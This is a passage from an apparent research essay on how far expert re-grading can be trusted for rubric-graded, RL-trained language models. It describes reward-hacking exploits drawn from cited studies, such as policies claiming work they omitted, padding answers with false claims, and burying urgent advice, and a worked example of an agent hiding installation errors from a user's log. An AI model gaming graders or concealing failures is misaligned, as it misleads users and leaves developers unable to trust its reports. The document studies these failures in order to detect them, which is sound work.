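The formula also bounds the grader's error rate. Shared errors can't outnumber the expert's own errors, so the grader's error rate can differ from the disagreement rate by at most the expert's error rate. Early on, this puts the grader's error rate within 8 points of 15.2%. Later it is within 24 points of 4%, so it could be anything from zero to 28%, and in the example it is 28%. A developer who knew the expert's error rate would see that 96% agreement was very little evidence of the grader's accuracy.

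### Why training pushes the errors together

Training and re-grading both remove wrong answers on which the grader and the expert disagree, but neither removes wrong answers that both accept. During training, the policy gets no reward for wrong answers that only the expert would accept, so it learns to avoid them. Re-grading exposes wrong answers that only the grader accepts, and the developer can then fix the grader.

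Suppose the developer studies the 9.6 early outputs that fooled only the grader and fixes all the faults behind them. The grader now accepts only 2.4 wrong outputs, and its accuracy rises to 97.6%, so re-grading has worked very well. But every wrong answer that still earns full reward now fools the expert too, compared with one in five before. If further training makes such answers more common, the grader's agreement with the expert won't reveal the increase.

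This argument about incentives doesn't show that the late scenario will happen. The policy may be unable to produce many answers that fool both the grader and the experts, and so have to answer correctly to earn its reward. A developer who never repairs the grader may be less likely to be falsely reassured, because the policy can keep using crude tricks that experts recognise, and agreement will then fall as it should. The agreement rate deserves the most suspicion after several successful repairs.

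The overlap can also exist from the start. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, human verdicts matched the flawed reward more closely than they matched true correctness.

### Why more experts may not help

Taking the majority verdict of three experts helps if their mistakes are independent and not too frequent. If each accepts 20% of wrong outputs, a majority accepts only 10.4%. But if each accepts 60%, a majority accepts 64.8%, which is slightly worse than asking one expert. And if the same outputs fool all three, the vote changes nothing, although three approvals look much more convincing than one.

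Experts may agree closely simply because a question is easy to answer consistently. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, asked three experts to rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. They measured agreement using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement was high (0.77) on how much practical advice a reply gave, which is visible in its wording, but only 0.29 on whether the reply communicated understanding of the other person's experiences and feelings.

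Kumar and colleagues use agreement between experts as their benchmark in place of a correct answer. This makes sense for empathy, where there may be no better standard, but a drug dose can be wrong however many people approve it. Their result also suggests that revising a rubric until experts agree on it is risky. The easiest way to raise agreement is to ask whether an answer mentions something, and a policy can easily learn to mention things.

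Statisticians have methods for estimating the error rates of several raters or tests when nobody knows the true answers. Dawid and Skene published one in 1979 for doctors who record different findings about the same patient. It starts with a guess at the true answers, estimates each doctor's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. Hui and Walter's 1980 method for medical tests compares two tests on two groups of patients, one with a higher rate of disease. Each group provides three independent figures, and the six figures are enough to solve for the six unknowns, which are the share of ill people in each group and the two error rates of each test.

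In their standard forms, both methods assume that raters err independently once the true answer is fixed. When they don't, the result can be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. Suppose the late batch in the example consists of two equal sets of questions, with 80% of outputs correct on one set and 40% on the other, and the expert and grader have the same error rates on both. Hui and Walter's method would fit these data perfectly and reach the following conclusions:

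| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are correct | 60% | 84% |
| Wrong outputs the expert accepts | 60% | 0% |
| Wrong outputs the grader accepts | 70% | 25% |

The method counts the 24 shared mistakes as correct answers because it assumes that errors are independent, and independent errors would not coincide this often. More elaborate versions allow for related errors, but they need extra data or assumptions about how closely the errors are related, which the developer doesn't know.

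### Which exploits would an expert notice?

How often graders and experts make the same errors depends on which tricks the policy learns. Several experiments from 2026 identified tricks that rubric rewards encourage. Language models, not experts, judged the trained policies' answers, so we can only estimate how easily experts would notice these tricks.

The crudest trick is to claim the work is done. In *OPD Before RL*, one task was to derive a formula from statistical physics. One policy wrote that it had presented the count, derived the distribution and met the rubric's criteria, and that its answer was at least 7,000 words long. The answer didn't include the derivation, but the grader gave it full marks. Another policy wrote out actual formulas and got 0.648.

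The first policy initially learned to imitate a stronger model that had been given the rubric and told to maximise the score. After 600 steps of subsequent reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for claims about their own correctness, structure or length. When the same grader re-marked the flagged answers, this time told to give no credit for mere claims, the policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A physicist would almost certainly have noticed the missing derivation. Re-grading even a few answers should expose this exploit, and changing the grader's instructions removes much of the reward for it.

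Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which their training graders gave credit that their panel of stronger models unanimously rejected into three kinds. In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 34.6%, the grader treated something unstated as stated, and in 29.4% it accepted something related but different. An expert who checks each part of a criterion should catch the first kind. The second may be harder to catch, because a physician who knows what the missing sentence should say may supply it without noticing.

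The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but in almost the same proportions. Different graders therefore seem to have similar weaknesses. This makes it harder to assume that their errors are independent, though it doesn't prove that they make mistakes on the same answers.

Longer answers are a subtler problem. In the medical run with the stronger grader, answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Panel members judging without the rubric scored the answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness. A 5 for factual correctness means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the fall from 4.85 to 4.00 represents roughly one more false claim per answer.

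An expert will notice that an answer is long but may miss the additional errors in it. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the criteria for including something tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with the number of these criteria met (−0.01). An expert who checks five claims per answer would therefore find about as many errors in answers that met more of these criteria as in answers that met fewer, even though the former tended to contain more errors in total.

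The rubrics encouraged this because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to things it should avoid. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe such a reward as measuring recall, the share of wanted content that an answer includes, but not precision, the share of the answer that is worth including. When they trained a model on medical questions with the usual reward, a strong language model chose the trained model's answers over the untrained model's only 10.6% of the time.

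Their alternative reward splits an answer into units of about a sentence. Each rubric criterion has one credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so five reminders to drink water get a fifth of a credit each. Precision is the share of sentences that earn enough credit and are also factually correct. The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, 0.9 for recall and 0.3 for precision give 0.45, while 0.7 for both gives 0.7. The policy trained this way covered about as much of the rubric in much shorter answers, and its win rate rose to 68.0%.

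This should make an expert's job easier, since there is less to check. But a language model still labels each sentence as true or false, so a false sentence that it labels true raises the reward. If experts also tend to believe that kind of sentence, re-grading won't catch the error.

Finally, a policy can bury the important part of an answer. In one emergency case from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. Scoring by adding up separate criteria allows this, because a correct decision about urgency can earn no more points than a reminder to stay hydrated. Whether an expert objects depends on what the expert is asked. One who goes through a checklist will find the advice and tick the box, and a diligent reader is more likely to find it than a frightened patient is.

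| Exploit | Would an expert notice? |
|---|---|
| Claims to contain a derivation that is missing | Almost certainly |
| Meets only part of a criterion | Yes, if they check every part |
| Implies a required point without stating it | Perhaps not, if they fill the gap themselves |
| Buries urgent advice | Yes, if asked about clarity |
| Adds claims, some of them false | Only by checking the claims |

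### How closely did Scale AI's panel match experts?

Mahmoud and colleagues work at Scale AI, which supplies training data. Their evidence depends on their panel being right when it overrules the training grader. They compared the panel with experts using about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field. Each score below, out of 100, averages how well an evaluator identified the criteria that experts passed and how well it identified those they failed.

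| Evaluator | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker training grader) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger training grader) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel members | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Panel's unanimous rejections | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel did better than the weaker grader but no better than the stronger one, so these verdicts are no reason to trust an individual panel member over the stronger grader when the two disagree. Yet the experiment counts a disagreement as the grader's mistake whenever all three panel members reject a newly credited criterion. In science, all three rejected 19% to 28% of newly credited criteria.

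Agreement among the three models is stronger evidence than one model's verdict only to the extent that their errors are independent. On the untrained policy's answers, each matched the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. That could be because they were nearly always right or because they made the same mistakes. The researchers call their estimates of the graders' mistakes lower bounds because the estimates count only unanimous rejections. That would follow only if the panel's unanimous rejections were always correct, and a score of 80 against experts suggests that they aren't.

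The larger gap is that the experts judged answers from GPT-4-era models instead of the trained policies. Their verdicts show that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers about as well as other good evaluators, but not how the panel or the experts would judge answers that training had shaped to satisfy a grader. The paper acknowledges this difference and the possibility that the panel and the graders share weaknesses. A few hundred expert verdicts on the disputed criteria, based on the trained policies' answers, would have tested the panel on the relevant cases.

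The finding about the weaker grader has some independent support. On HealthBench, a separate test with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained with that grader peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the stronger grader finished at 0.316. But on HealthBench, too, a language model did the grading, using the physicians' criteria.

### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

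Some errors that graders and experts share come from missing information. For example, an AI agent may spend an hour changing files and then show only a short log, so a grader and an expert who read the log miss the same things. *When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses this situation.

One of its examples is an agent that installs two pieces of software and can hide error messages from the log. Suppose the second installation fails half the time. A success is worth 10 to the user, skipping the attempt 0, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −8 because the user doesn't know to fix it. (These values are invented too.) Successes always appear in the log. If the log doesn't mention the second program, the user thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent skipped it, and so values that log at 0.2 × −8 = −1.6.

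| What the agent does | True average value | Value in the user's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.6 |
| Tries and logs errors | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries and hides errors | 1.0 | 4.2 |

Training on this user's feedback favours hiding errors, although logging them is better for the user. Training stops favouring this only if the user believes that more than 62.5% of silent logs come from hidden failures.

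The paper writes the true average value of a policy as J and its value in the evaluator's eyes as J_obs. The average amount by which the evaluator overrates what happened is E⁺, and the average amount by which they underrate it is E⁻. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

For the agent that hides errors, this is 4.2 = 1.0 + 3.2 − 0. Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy looks better than a reference policy and the evaluator overrates it more than the reference. Overjustification, the other failure, occurs when the evaluator underrates the policy less than the reference, but the policy is actually worse because it gives up something valuable to make a good impression.

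Overjustification can happen when an agent's silence means it succeeded. Suppose an installation always works and is worth 10 to the user, or 8 if the user has to read a long log about it. A user who thinks silence is equally likely to mean success or a skipped installation, worth 0, values a silent result at 5. The agent then earns more by producing the long log, which wastes the user's time. The long medical answers are partly similar because they include everything the grader might look for, but overjustification alone doesn't explain why some of their extra claims are false.

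The main theorem shows that at least one of the two failures must occur when a policy that looks best is not actually the best. Compared with the best policy, it has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This means that its E⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its E⁻ is lower, which is overjustification, or both. The theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, and that training finds the policy with the highest J_obs.

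For yes-or-no verdicts, the approval rate equals the percentage of outputs that are correct, plus the percentage that are false positives, minus the percentage that are false negatives. In the late batch, the expert's approval rate is 60% + 24% − 0% = 84%.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an expert who only re-grades, because the expert's verdicts aren't used to train the policy. But if the grader and the expert see the same log, neither can distinguish between two events that would both produce it. Adding more experts or giving them more time with the log won't help, because the log doesn't contain the information needed to tell the events apart.

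The paper also considers correcting for what the evaluator couldn't see. In three of four toy cases, a learning method given the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy where ordinary training failed, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the feedback fit more than one account of what the user wanted. A real expert's beliefs would be much harder to know, so showing the expert what the agent did is probably the more practical remedy.

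### Warning signs a developer can look for

A developer can't count shared errors from verdicts alone, but can look for signs that they are growing. One sign is a rise in agreement that no fix to the grader explains, especially if experts also approve more outputs while a separate measure of quality stays flat. Another is a fall in the number of outputs that only the expert accepts. In the invented example, this number falls from 5.6 to zero, as expected when a policy learns to avoid whatever the grader rejects. Better experts would produce the same fall, so it justifies an investigation but doesn't prove there is a problem.

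Developers can easily track possible warning signs in the outputs across checkpoints, such as changes in length, the number of factual claims, the position of the most important advice and the use of self-praise. They can also ask some experts to compare whole answers from early and late checkpoints without the rubric. If the experts increasingly prefer the early answers while the rubric score climbs, the rubric is probably rewarding the wrong things.

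Another sign is a growing split between judges. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the same model family as the training grader was more lenient than an outside judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On about a quarter of the physicians' criteria, it passed answers from before training that the outside judge failed, and this rose to nearly half after training. But the choice of outside judge matters. When two such judges compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answer in 1.2% of pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. A split that wide means somebody has to check the answers, but it doesn't show which judge is right.

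Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. At each checkpoint, the policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt, and the developer compares the probability of those answers with and without the rubric. As the policy learns what the rubric requires, the two probabilities converge. With the weaker grader, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training reward kept rising until about the end. A developer could have used this signal to stop training earlier. But the researchers validated it against their panel, not against experts, and it can't reveal a false belief that the policy still repeats when the rubric is in its prompt.

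## How can one measure how often experts are fooled?

To measure how often experts make mistakes, a developer has to give them some outputs that it already knows are right or wrong, without telling them which are which.

Each item also needs a definite answer, so the expert's job is to check whether a specific claim is true, such as the claim that 400 mEq is a safe first dose for the man in the bicarbonate case.

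### Running the test

At each checkpoint, the developer mixes unmarked known-answer items, some correct and some wrong, into the outputs that the experts are re-grading. The experts answer the same question about every output, giving a verdict, their confidence in it and a short reason. The developer then calculates the share of wrong items that the experts accept (the false positive rate) and the share of correct items that they accept (the true positive rate). Both rates are needed because an expert who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero.

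The reasons matter because an expert can reject a wrong answer without noticing what is wrong with it. A physician who rejects the 400 mEq answer for being too long would probably have accepted a shorter version with the same dose. Confidence matters because a developer is likely to seek a second opinion on a hesitant verdict but not on a confident one, so confident mistakes do more damage.

The wrong answers shown to experts should come from the checkpoint under test, or at least closely resemble its work. If experts see the same kind of old wrong answers at every checkpoint, their false positive rate can change only because the experts have changed, so it doesn't measure whether the policy's errors have become more convincing.

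The organisers also have to check their own answer key. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers tried to induce models to adopt particular false claims, then tested whether automatic judges could tell which answers had done so. The judges flagged some answers that the researchers had labelled as avoiding the false claim. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none was genuine. Most of the answers contained another error or had the wrong label. One answer avoided a false claim about new rules from the US financial regulator, but credited those rules with an effect that came from an accounting standard. An expert would be right to reject this answer, but an organiser who checked only for the original false claim would wrongly count the rejection as a mistake.

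### From approval to correctness

Experts approve correct outputs at the true positive rate and wrong outputs at the false positive rate. Their overall approval rate is therefore

approval = share correct × true positive rate + share wrong × false positive rate

Since the two shares add up to 1, the developer can solve for the share that is correct:

share correct = (approval − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

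Here, approval means the experts' approval of the ordinary outputs, not the known-answer items. Suppose they approve 70% of the ordinary outputs at each of two checkpoints, with a true positive rate of 95% both times.

| False positive rate | Calculation | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | (70 − 20) / (95 − 20) | 66.7% |
| 45% | (70 − 45) / (95 − 45) | 50% |

The approval rate hasn't changed, but a sixth of all outputs have gone from correct to wrong. The formula also gives the correct figure for the late batch of the earlier invented example, where approval was 84%, the false positive rate 60% and the true positive rate 100%. The result is (84 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 60%, whereas Hui and Walter's method, which used no known answers, gave 84%. However, the formula estimates only the overall share of outputs that are correct and doesn't identify which approved outputs are wrong.

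In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, treating human verdicts as correct. A developer can apply the same correction to the human graders by testing them on items with known answers.

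The formula works only if experts accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones, a condition that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also states for automatic judges. The result can also serve as a rough check on the known wrong items. If experts approve 40% of ordinary outputs but 45% of these items, the formula gives a negative share of correct outputs, which is impossible. Unless this is due to chance, the known wrong items must be more convincing than the policy's usual errors.

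### Why each checkpoint needs its own rate

The error rates need to be measured again for each checkpoint. A developer who applied the early checkpoint's 20% to the later one would get a corrected figure of 66.7% both times and wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this with automatic judges. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on questions with known answers. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 38 points for Qwen's answers but by only 9 points for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. When Fiedler used shared error rates for both models, one of the comparisons wrongly showed, with high confidence, that the more accurate model was worse.

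The small gap magnifies errors in the approval rate because the formula divides by the gap. With a gap of 9 points, a one-point error in the approval rate becomes an error of about 11 points in the estimated share of correct outputs.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula tolerates some differences between the known-answer items and the ordinary outputs. For example, the share of correct answers can differ, as long as the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. Training that makes wrong answers more persuasive breaks this condition. Researchers sometimes have to assume that it holds. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to correct the results of software that detected similar comments in 65,704 pairs. The sample used to measure the software's errors contained no pairs of two human comments, and the paper calls its assumption that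 the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

### How many items does it take?

With 50 wrong items and a false positive rate near 30%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 13 points either way. With 200 wrong items, it is about 6 points. To tell a rate of 20% at one checkpoint from 40% at another, a developer needs roughly 80 wrong items at each. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

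These figures apply to one verdict on each of 80 different items. The developer would learn less from 80 verdicts by ten experts who each judged the same eight items.

The corrected share is harder to pin down than the false positive rate, since it depends on three estimates. Write A for approval on n ordinary outputs, F for the false positive rate on w wrong items, T for the true positive rate on c correct items, and S for the share correct. Leaving out an adjustment for small samples, Lee and colleagues' margin of error is

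1.96 × √[A(1−A)/n + (1−S)² F(1−F)/w + S² T(1−T)/c] / (T − F)

With 200 ordinary outputs and 80 items of each kind, this gives 66.7% plus or minus 10 points at the early checkpoint and 50% plus or minus 17 points at the late one. The difference of about 17 points has a margin of error of 20 points, so it could be due to chance. The rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 45% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer would know that experts were being fooled more often, but would need more data to estimate how much quality had fallen.

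To decide how many items should be correct and how many wrong, Lee and colleagues suggest running a pilot with about ten of each, then using the split that gives the narrowest margin of error. In this example, the best split is roughly equal at the early checkpoint. At the late checkpoint, where experts' verdicts on wrong outputs are less predictable and half the outputs are wrong, the best split is more than two wrong items for each correct one.

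The mix can also change how experts behave. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching X-ray images missed more targets, and raised fewer false alarms, when 2% of the images contained a target than when half did. If a third of the 200 ordinary outputs are wrong, adding 80 wrong items alone would raise the share of wrong outputs to 52%, while adding 80 correct ones as well would keep it to 41%. The correction still works after such a shift because experts judge the ordinary outputs in the same frame of mind as the added ones. But their false positive rate may be lower than it would be in a round without added items.

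This is a lot of work for specialists. If each output takes 15 minutes, 160 known-answer items add 40 hours at every checkpoint.

### Reviewers who missed most of the planted errors

Medical journals have run such tests on their reviewers for decades. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the weaknesses. One group didn't know it was taking part in a study, and the trial found no significant difference between groups. This is mildly reassuring for developers who tell experts that their accuracy is being measured.

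*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a repeat of the exercise with 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. Each reviewer received three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30% of the major errors. Short training courses made little difference, so a developer shouldn't expect brief training to fix a high false positive rate.

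These figures aren't false positive rates, because reviewers wrote open-ended reports and may have noticed errors they didn't mention, and because one serious flaw is enough to reject a paper. Reviewers most often detected a biased procedure for assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection identified it, compared with under 40% of those who didn't. Asking experts about a specific claim in each output avoids the ambiguity of open-ended reports, but it would also make errors easier to find by showing experts where to look, unless the question is the same for every output.

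### What airports learned from inserted guns and bombs

Airport security has the longest-running version of the method. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto the image of a passenger's bag, and the screener presses a button when they spot a threat. They then learn immediately whether it was a projection.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with their results on covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the projections had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

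But the screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn that someone who catches 90% of the projections won't catch 90% of real threats. Detection rates on the projections were good for comparing screeners but too high as estimates of how many threats they would stop.

About 100 projections per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, the same reliability took 189 projections because average scores had risen so high that screeners differed little. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the stored images. Judging individual experts therefore takes far more items than estimating a rate for the whole group, and the items become less useful as they are reused.

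Some projections are recognizably fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections, and about a third showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto a bag.

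A planted error in a text can stand out for the same reason. If an organiser takes a correct answer about the bicarbonate case and changes 150 mEq to 400, the rest of the answer still explains why the first correction should be small, so a careful reader will notice the contradiction. A policy that arrived at 400 mEq itself would probably have written an explanation that supported it.

### Experts who checked AI outputs

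In the study of specialists closest to expert re-grading, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors (Biro et al., 2025, summarised in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, 2026). They caught only about a quarter to a third of them, and did about equally badly on factual errors and omissions. If a developer's re-graders had the same error rates, they would let through at least two in three wrong messages.

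In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience check an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The participants first scored the videos themselves, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed with each one. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, without marking them. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

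If one picks an altered score and a sound one at random, there is a 77% chance that the participant agreed less with the altered one. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it leaves plenty of room for mistakes. The conditions were also favourable, because the participants had already formed their own opinions. And the researchers dropped eight of the 34 altered scores because experts had no clear consensus on the error or because spotting it required knowledge from outside the video. This makes the answer key more trustworthy, but it removes the kinds of error that specialists are most needed for.

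Both studies show that the method works on people who check AI outputs, but neither compared outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether training changes the result.

### Where should the wrong items come from?

The main weakness of known-answer items is that their errors may differ from the policy's. If experts accept 20% of planted errors but 45% of the policy's real ones, a developer who relies on the planted ones will again estimate that 66.7% of outputs are correct when only half are. There are three main sources of wrong items:

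| Source | Main advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that people plant | Cheap, with a known location | Easier than real errors, or of another kind |
| Outputs of a model trained to fool | Whole answer built around the error | More misleading than ordinary outputs |
| Real errors that an independent check exposes | The policy's own mistakes | Scarce, and limited to what the check can find |

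People who plant errors have to guess which ones experts will find hard to spot, and a language model may be a poor guide. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study didn't find omissions especially hard to spot compared with other errors. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

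Planted faults can differ greatly from those that arise in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues' probe detected only the planted ones, although a model that OpenAI trained on inserted bugs also found natural ones.

Training a model to fool people, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky prover, avoids the contradictions that an edited answer contains. But the resulting false positive rate measures how often experts accept wrong answers designed to fool them. This is a useful stress test, and experts who pass it can probably handle accidental errors of the same kind. If they fail, the developer still doesn't know how often the policy produces answers that misleading.

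Real errors are the best source of known-answer items when an independent check can find them. They can also look quite unlike the errors an organiser would invent. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert review of 100 claims that an AI system's automatic verifier had accepted found five that were wrong, none of them fabricated. Two put the threshold for a fast heart rhythm at 175 beats per minute where the guideline says 170, and another upgraded a recommendation to a stronger class. A developer could test other experts with errors like these.

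Collecting enough wrongly accepted claims takes a lot of checking. After adjusting for how the reviewers chose the sample, the paper estimates that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong. At that rate, finding 80 errors would require checking about 2,500 claims. Checking only claims that a second automatic judge disputed would be much quicker, since three of the 11 such claims in the sample were wrong. But this would mainly find errors that an automatic judge can already flag, and would miss those that fool everyone.

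The developer also has to check a random sample of outputs, regardless of whether experts approved them. If the developer checks only outputs that experts approved, every error the developer finds will be one that fooled an expert, and the measured false positive rate will be 100%.

The correction formula needs the rate for all the errors that a checkpoint makes. A rate like the one Wen and colleagues reported wouldn't work, because it covers only questions that both models got wrong.

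Most developers will probably have to combine sources, using planted errors routinely and real ones where they can get them. In the part of a field where an independent check exists, the developer can give the same experts both kinds of error and measure how much more often they accept the real ones. This comparison needs to be repeated at later checkpoints, because a policy's errors may become subtler as experts catch the crude ones. Experts would then accept a larger share of the real errors while still accepting planted ones at the same rate.

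## Do more time and machine help make experts more accurate?

More time helps experts catch errors they can recognise but haven't had a chance to look for, but it helps much less with errors they lack the knowledge to see. Machine help can make people more or less accurate, depending largely on what the machine shows them.

### What extra time can and can't fix

*QuALITY*, the reading dataset that Wen and colleagues used, measured the effect of haste. Five people answered each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the passage and then 5 seconds to choose among four options. On half of the questions, most of the five answered incorrectly. Other people then read the passages without a time limit, and their majority answer was correct on 89.1% of these hard questions and 97.0% of the rest.

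These figures overstate the general benefit of time because the team kept only questions that careful readers could settle. Also, with only five hurried people per question, some questions must have been classed as hard by chance.

The careful readers weren't especially slow, either. When the team checked its questions without a time limit, people took an estimated 50 to 60 minutes to read a passage and answer its 20 questions. That is at most three minutes per question, the same as the limit for Wen and colleagues' readers. The comparison is loose, because these people read the whole passage before answering its questions and didn't face a persuasive wrong argument. Still, a developer with a fixed budget might get more accurate grades by having each expert grade several answers about the same case, rather than unrelated answers with a few minutes for each.

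Rein and colleagues' GPQA (2023), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, shows that time does little to make up for a lack of knowledge. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields spent over 30 minutes per question on average, with free use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Specialists who had or were working towards a PhD in the field got 65%, or 74% excluding clear mistakes they identified in retrospect.

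GPQA's question writers wanted questions that a web search can't answer, so GPQA probably understates what an outsider can usually do in half an hour. It also didn't test specialists under different time limits, so it doesn't show whether another hour would have helped them. It does show that specialists can be wrong on a quarter or more of the hard questions in their own field.

Reviewers can also have plenty of time and use it badly. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review programs that contained planted bugs. The contractors took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals, yet they caught substantially fewer bugs than language models did. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge (of particular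 Python libraries, for example), and then to the difficulty of the bugs. More time might have helped with the short reviews, but only if the contractors had used it to check more of the program.

Extra time could make reviewers more accurate even if slow reviews are no more accurate than fast ones, because people slow down when they find something hard. Wen and colleagues' evaluators spent slightly more effort on the trained model's programs and still made more mistakes. In a fact-checking experiment with 80 people, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found almost no correlation between time and accuracy (0.099). To measure the benefit of extra time, an experiment has to vary the time limit while keeping the outputs the same.

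### How to choose a time limit

A time limit makes verdicts easier to compare across checkpoints. If experts spent ten minutes per answer at an early checkpoint and four at a late one, a developer couldn't tell whether a higher approval rate came from changes in the policy or from less time spent checking. But if the limit is too short to check the answer, experts have to judge mostly by presentation. Their verdicts may then agree closely because they are all reacting to the same fluent text.

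A time limit can also become too short as answers grow during training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the stronger grader, answers nearly tripled in length. An expert with five minutes per answer would then have under two minutes to check as much text as a whole answer contained at the start.

A developer can test the limit by having experts grade the same outputs under a short limit, a long limit and no limit. Different experts should work under each limit, assigned at random, because someone who has already judged an output will remember it. The outputs should include wrong ones from an early and a late checkpoint, so that the developer can see whether experts with more time accept fewer of them. These invented false positive rates show two possible results:

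| Time per output | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint, result A | Late checkpoint, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 30% | 55% | 55% |
| 30 minutes | 20% | 24% | 52% |
| No limit | 18% | 22% | 50% |

With result A, the late errors are much harder to spot in five minutes but hardly any harder in thirty, so the developer should extend the limit. With result B, thirty minutes makes almost no difference, and the experts probably need other knowledge, more information or help. The five-minute figures are the same in both results, so a developer who tried only the short limit couldn't tell them apart.

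Correct outputs belong in the test too, in case experts with more time simply reject more of everything.

With 80 wrong and 80 correct outputs from one checkpoint, the thirty-minute condition alone takes 80 hours of experts' time, so it makes more sense to run the test when choosing the time limit, and perhaps once more late in training, than at every checkpoint. Between these runs, the developer can give a few ordinary outputs to a second expert with more time. Google's experts changed their minds about one of Aletheia's proofs in this way, after accepting it on a quick reading. If the second expert rejects an output that the first approved and names a specific error, the developer can check that error.

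### Help that makes people repeat the machine's mistakes

An AI assistant might help experts when more time isn't enough, but a large test of this idea had discouraging results. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on eight sets of questions with known answers. The tasks included checking facts, detecting deception by a model and recognising unsafe plans. Three people judged each item, and their most common answer counted.

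Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short justification. The answers appeared in random order, with no indication of which one Sonnet ranked highest.

| Share of correct verdicts | Alone | With Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| All items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Items Sonnet got right | about 76% | about 84% |
| Items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |

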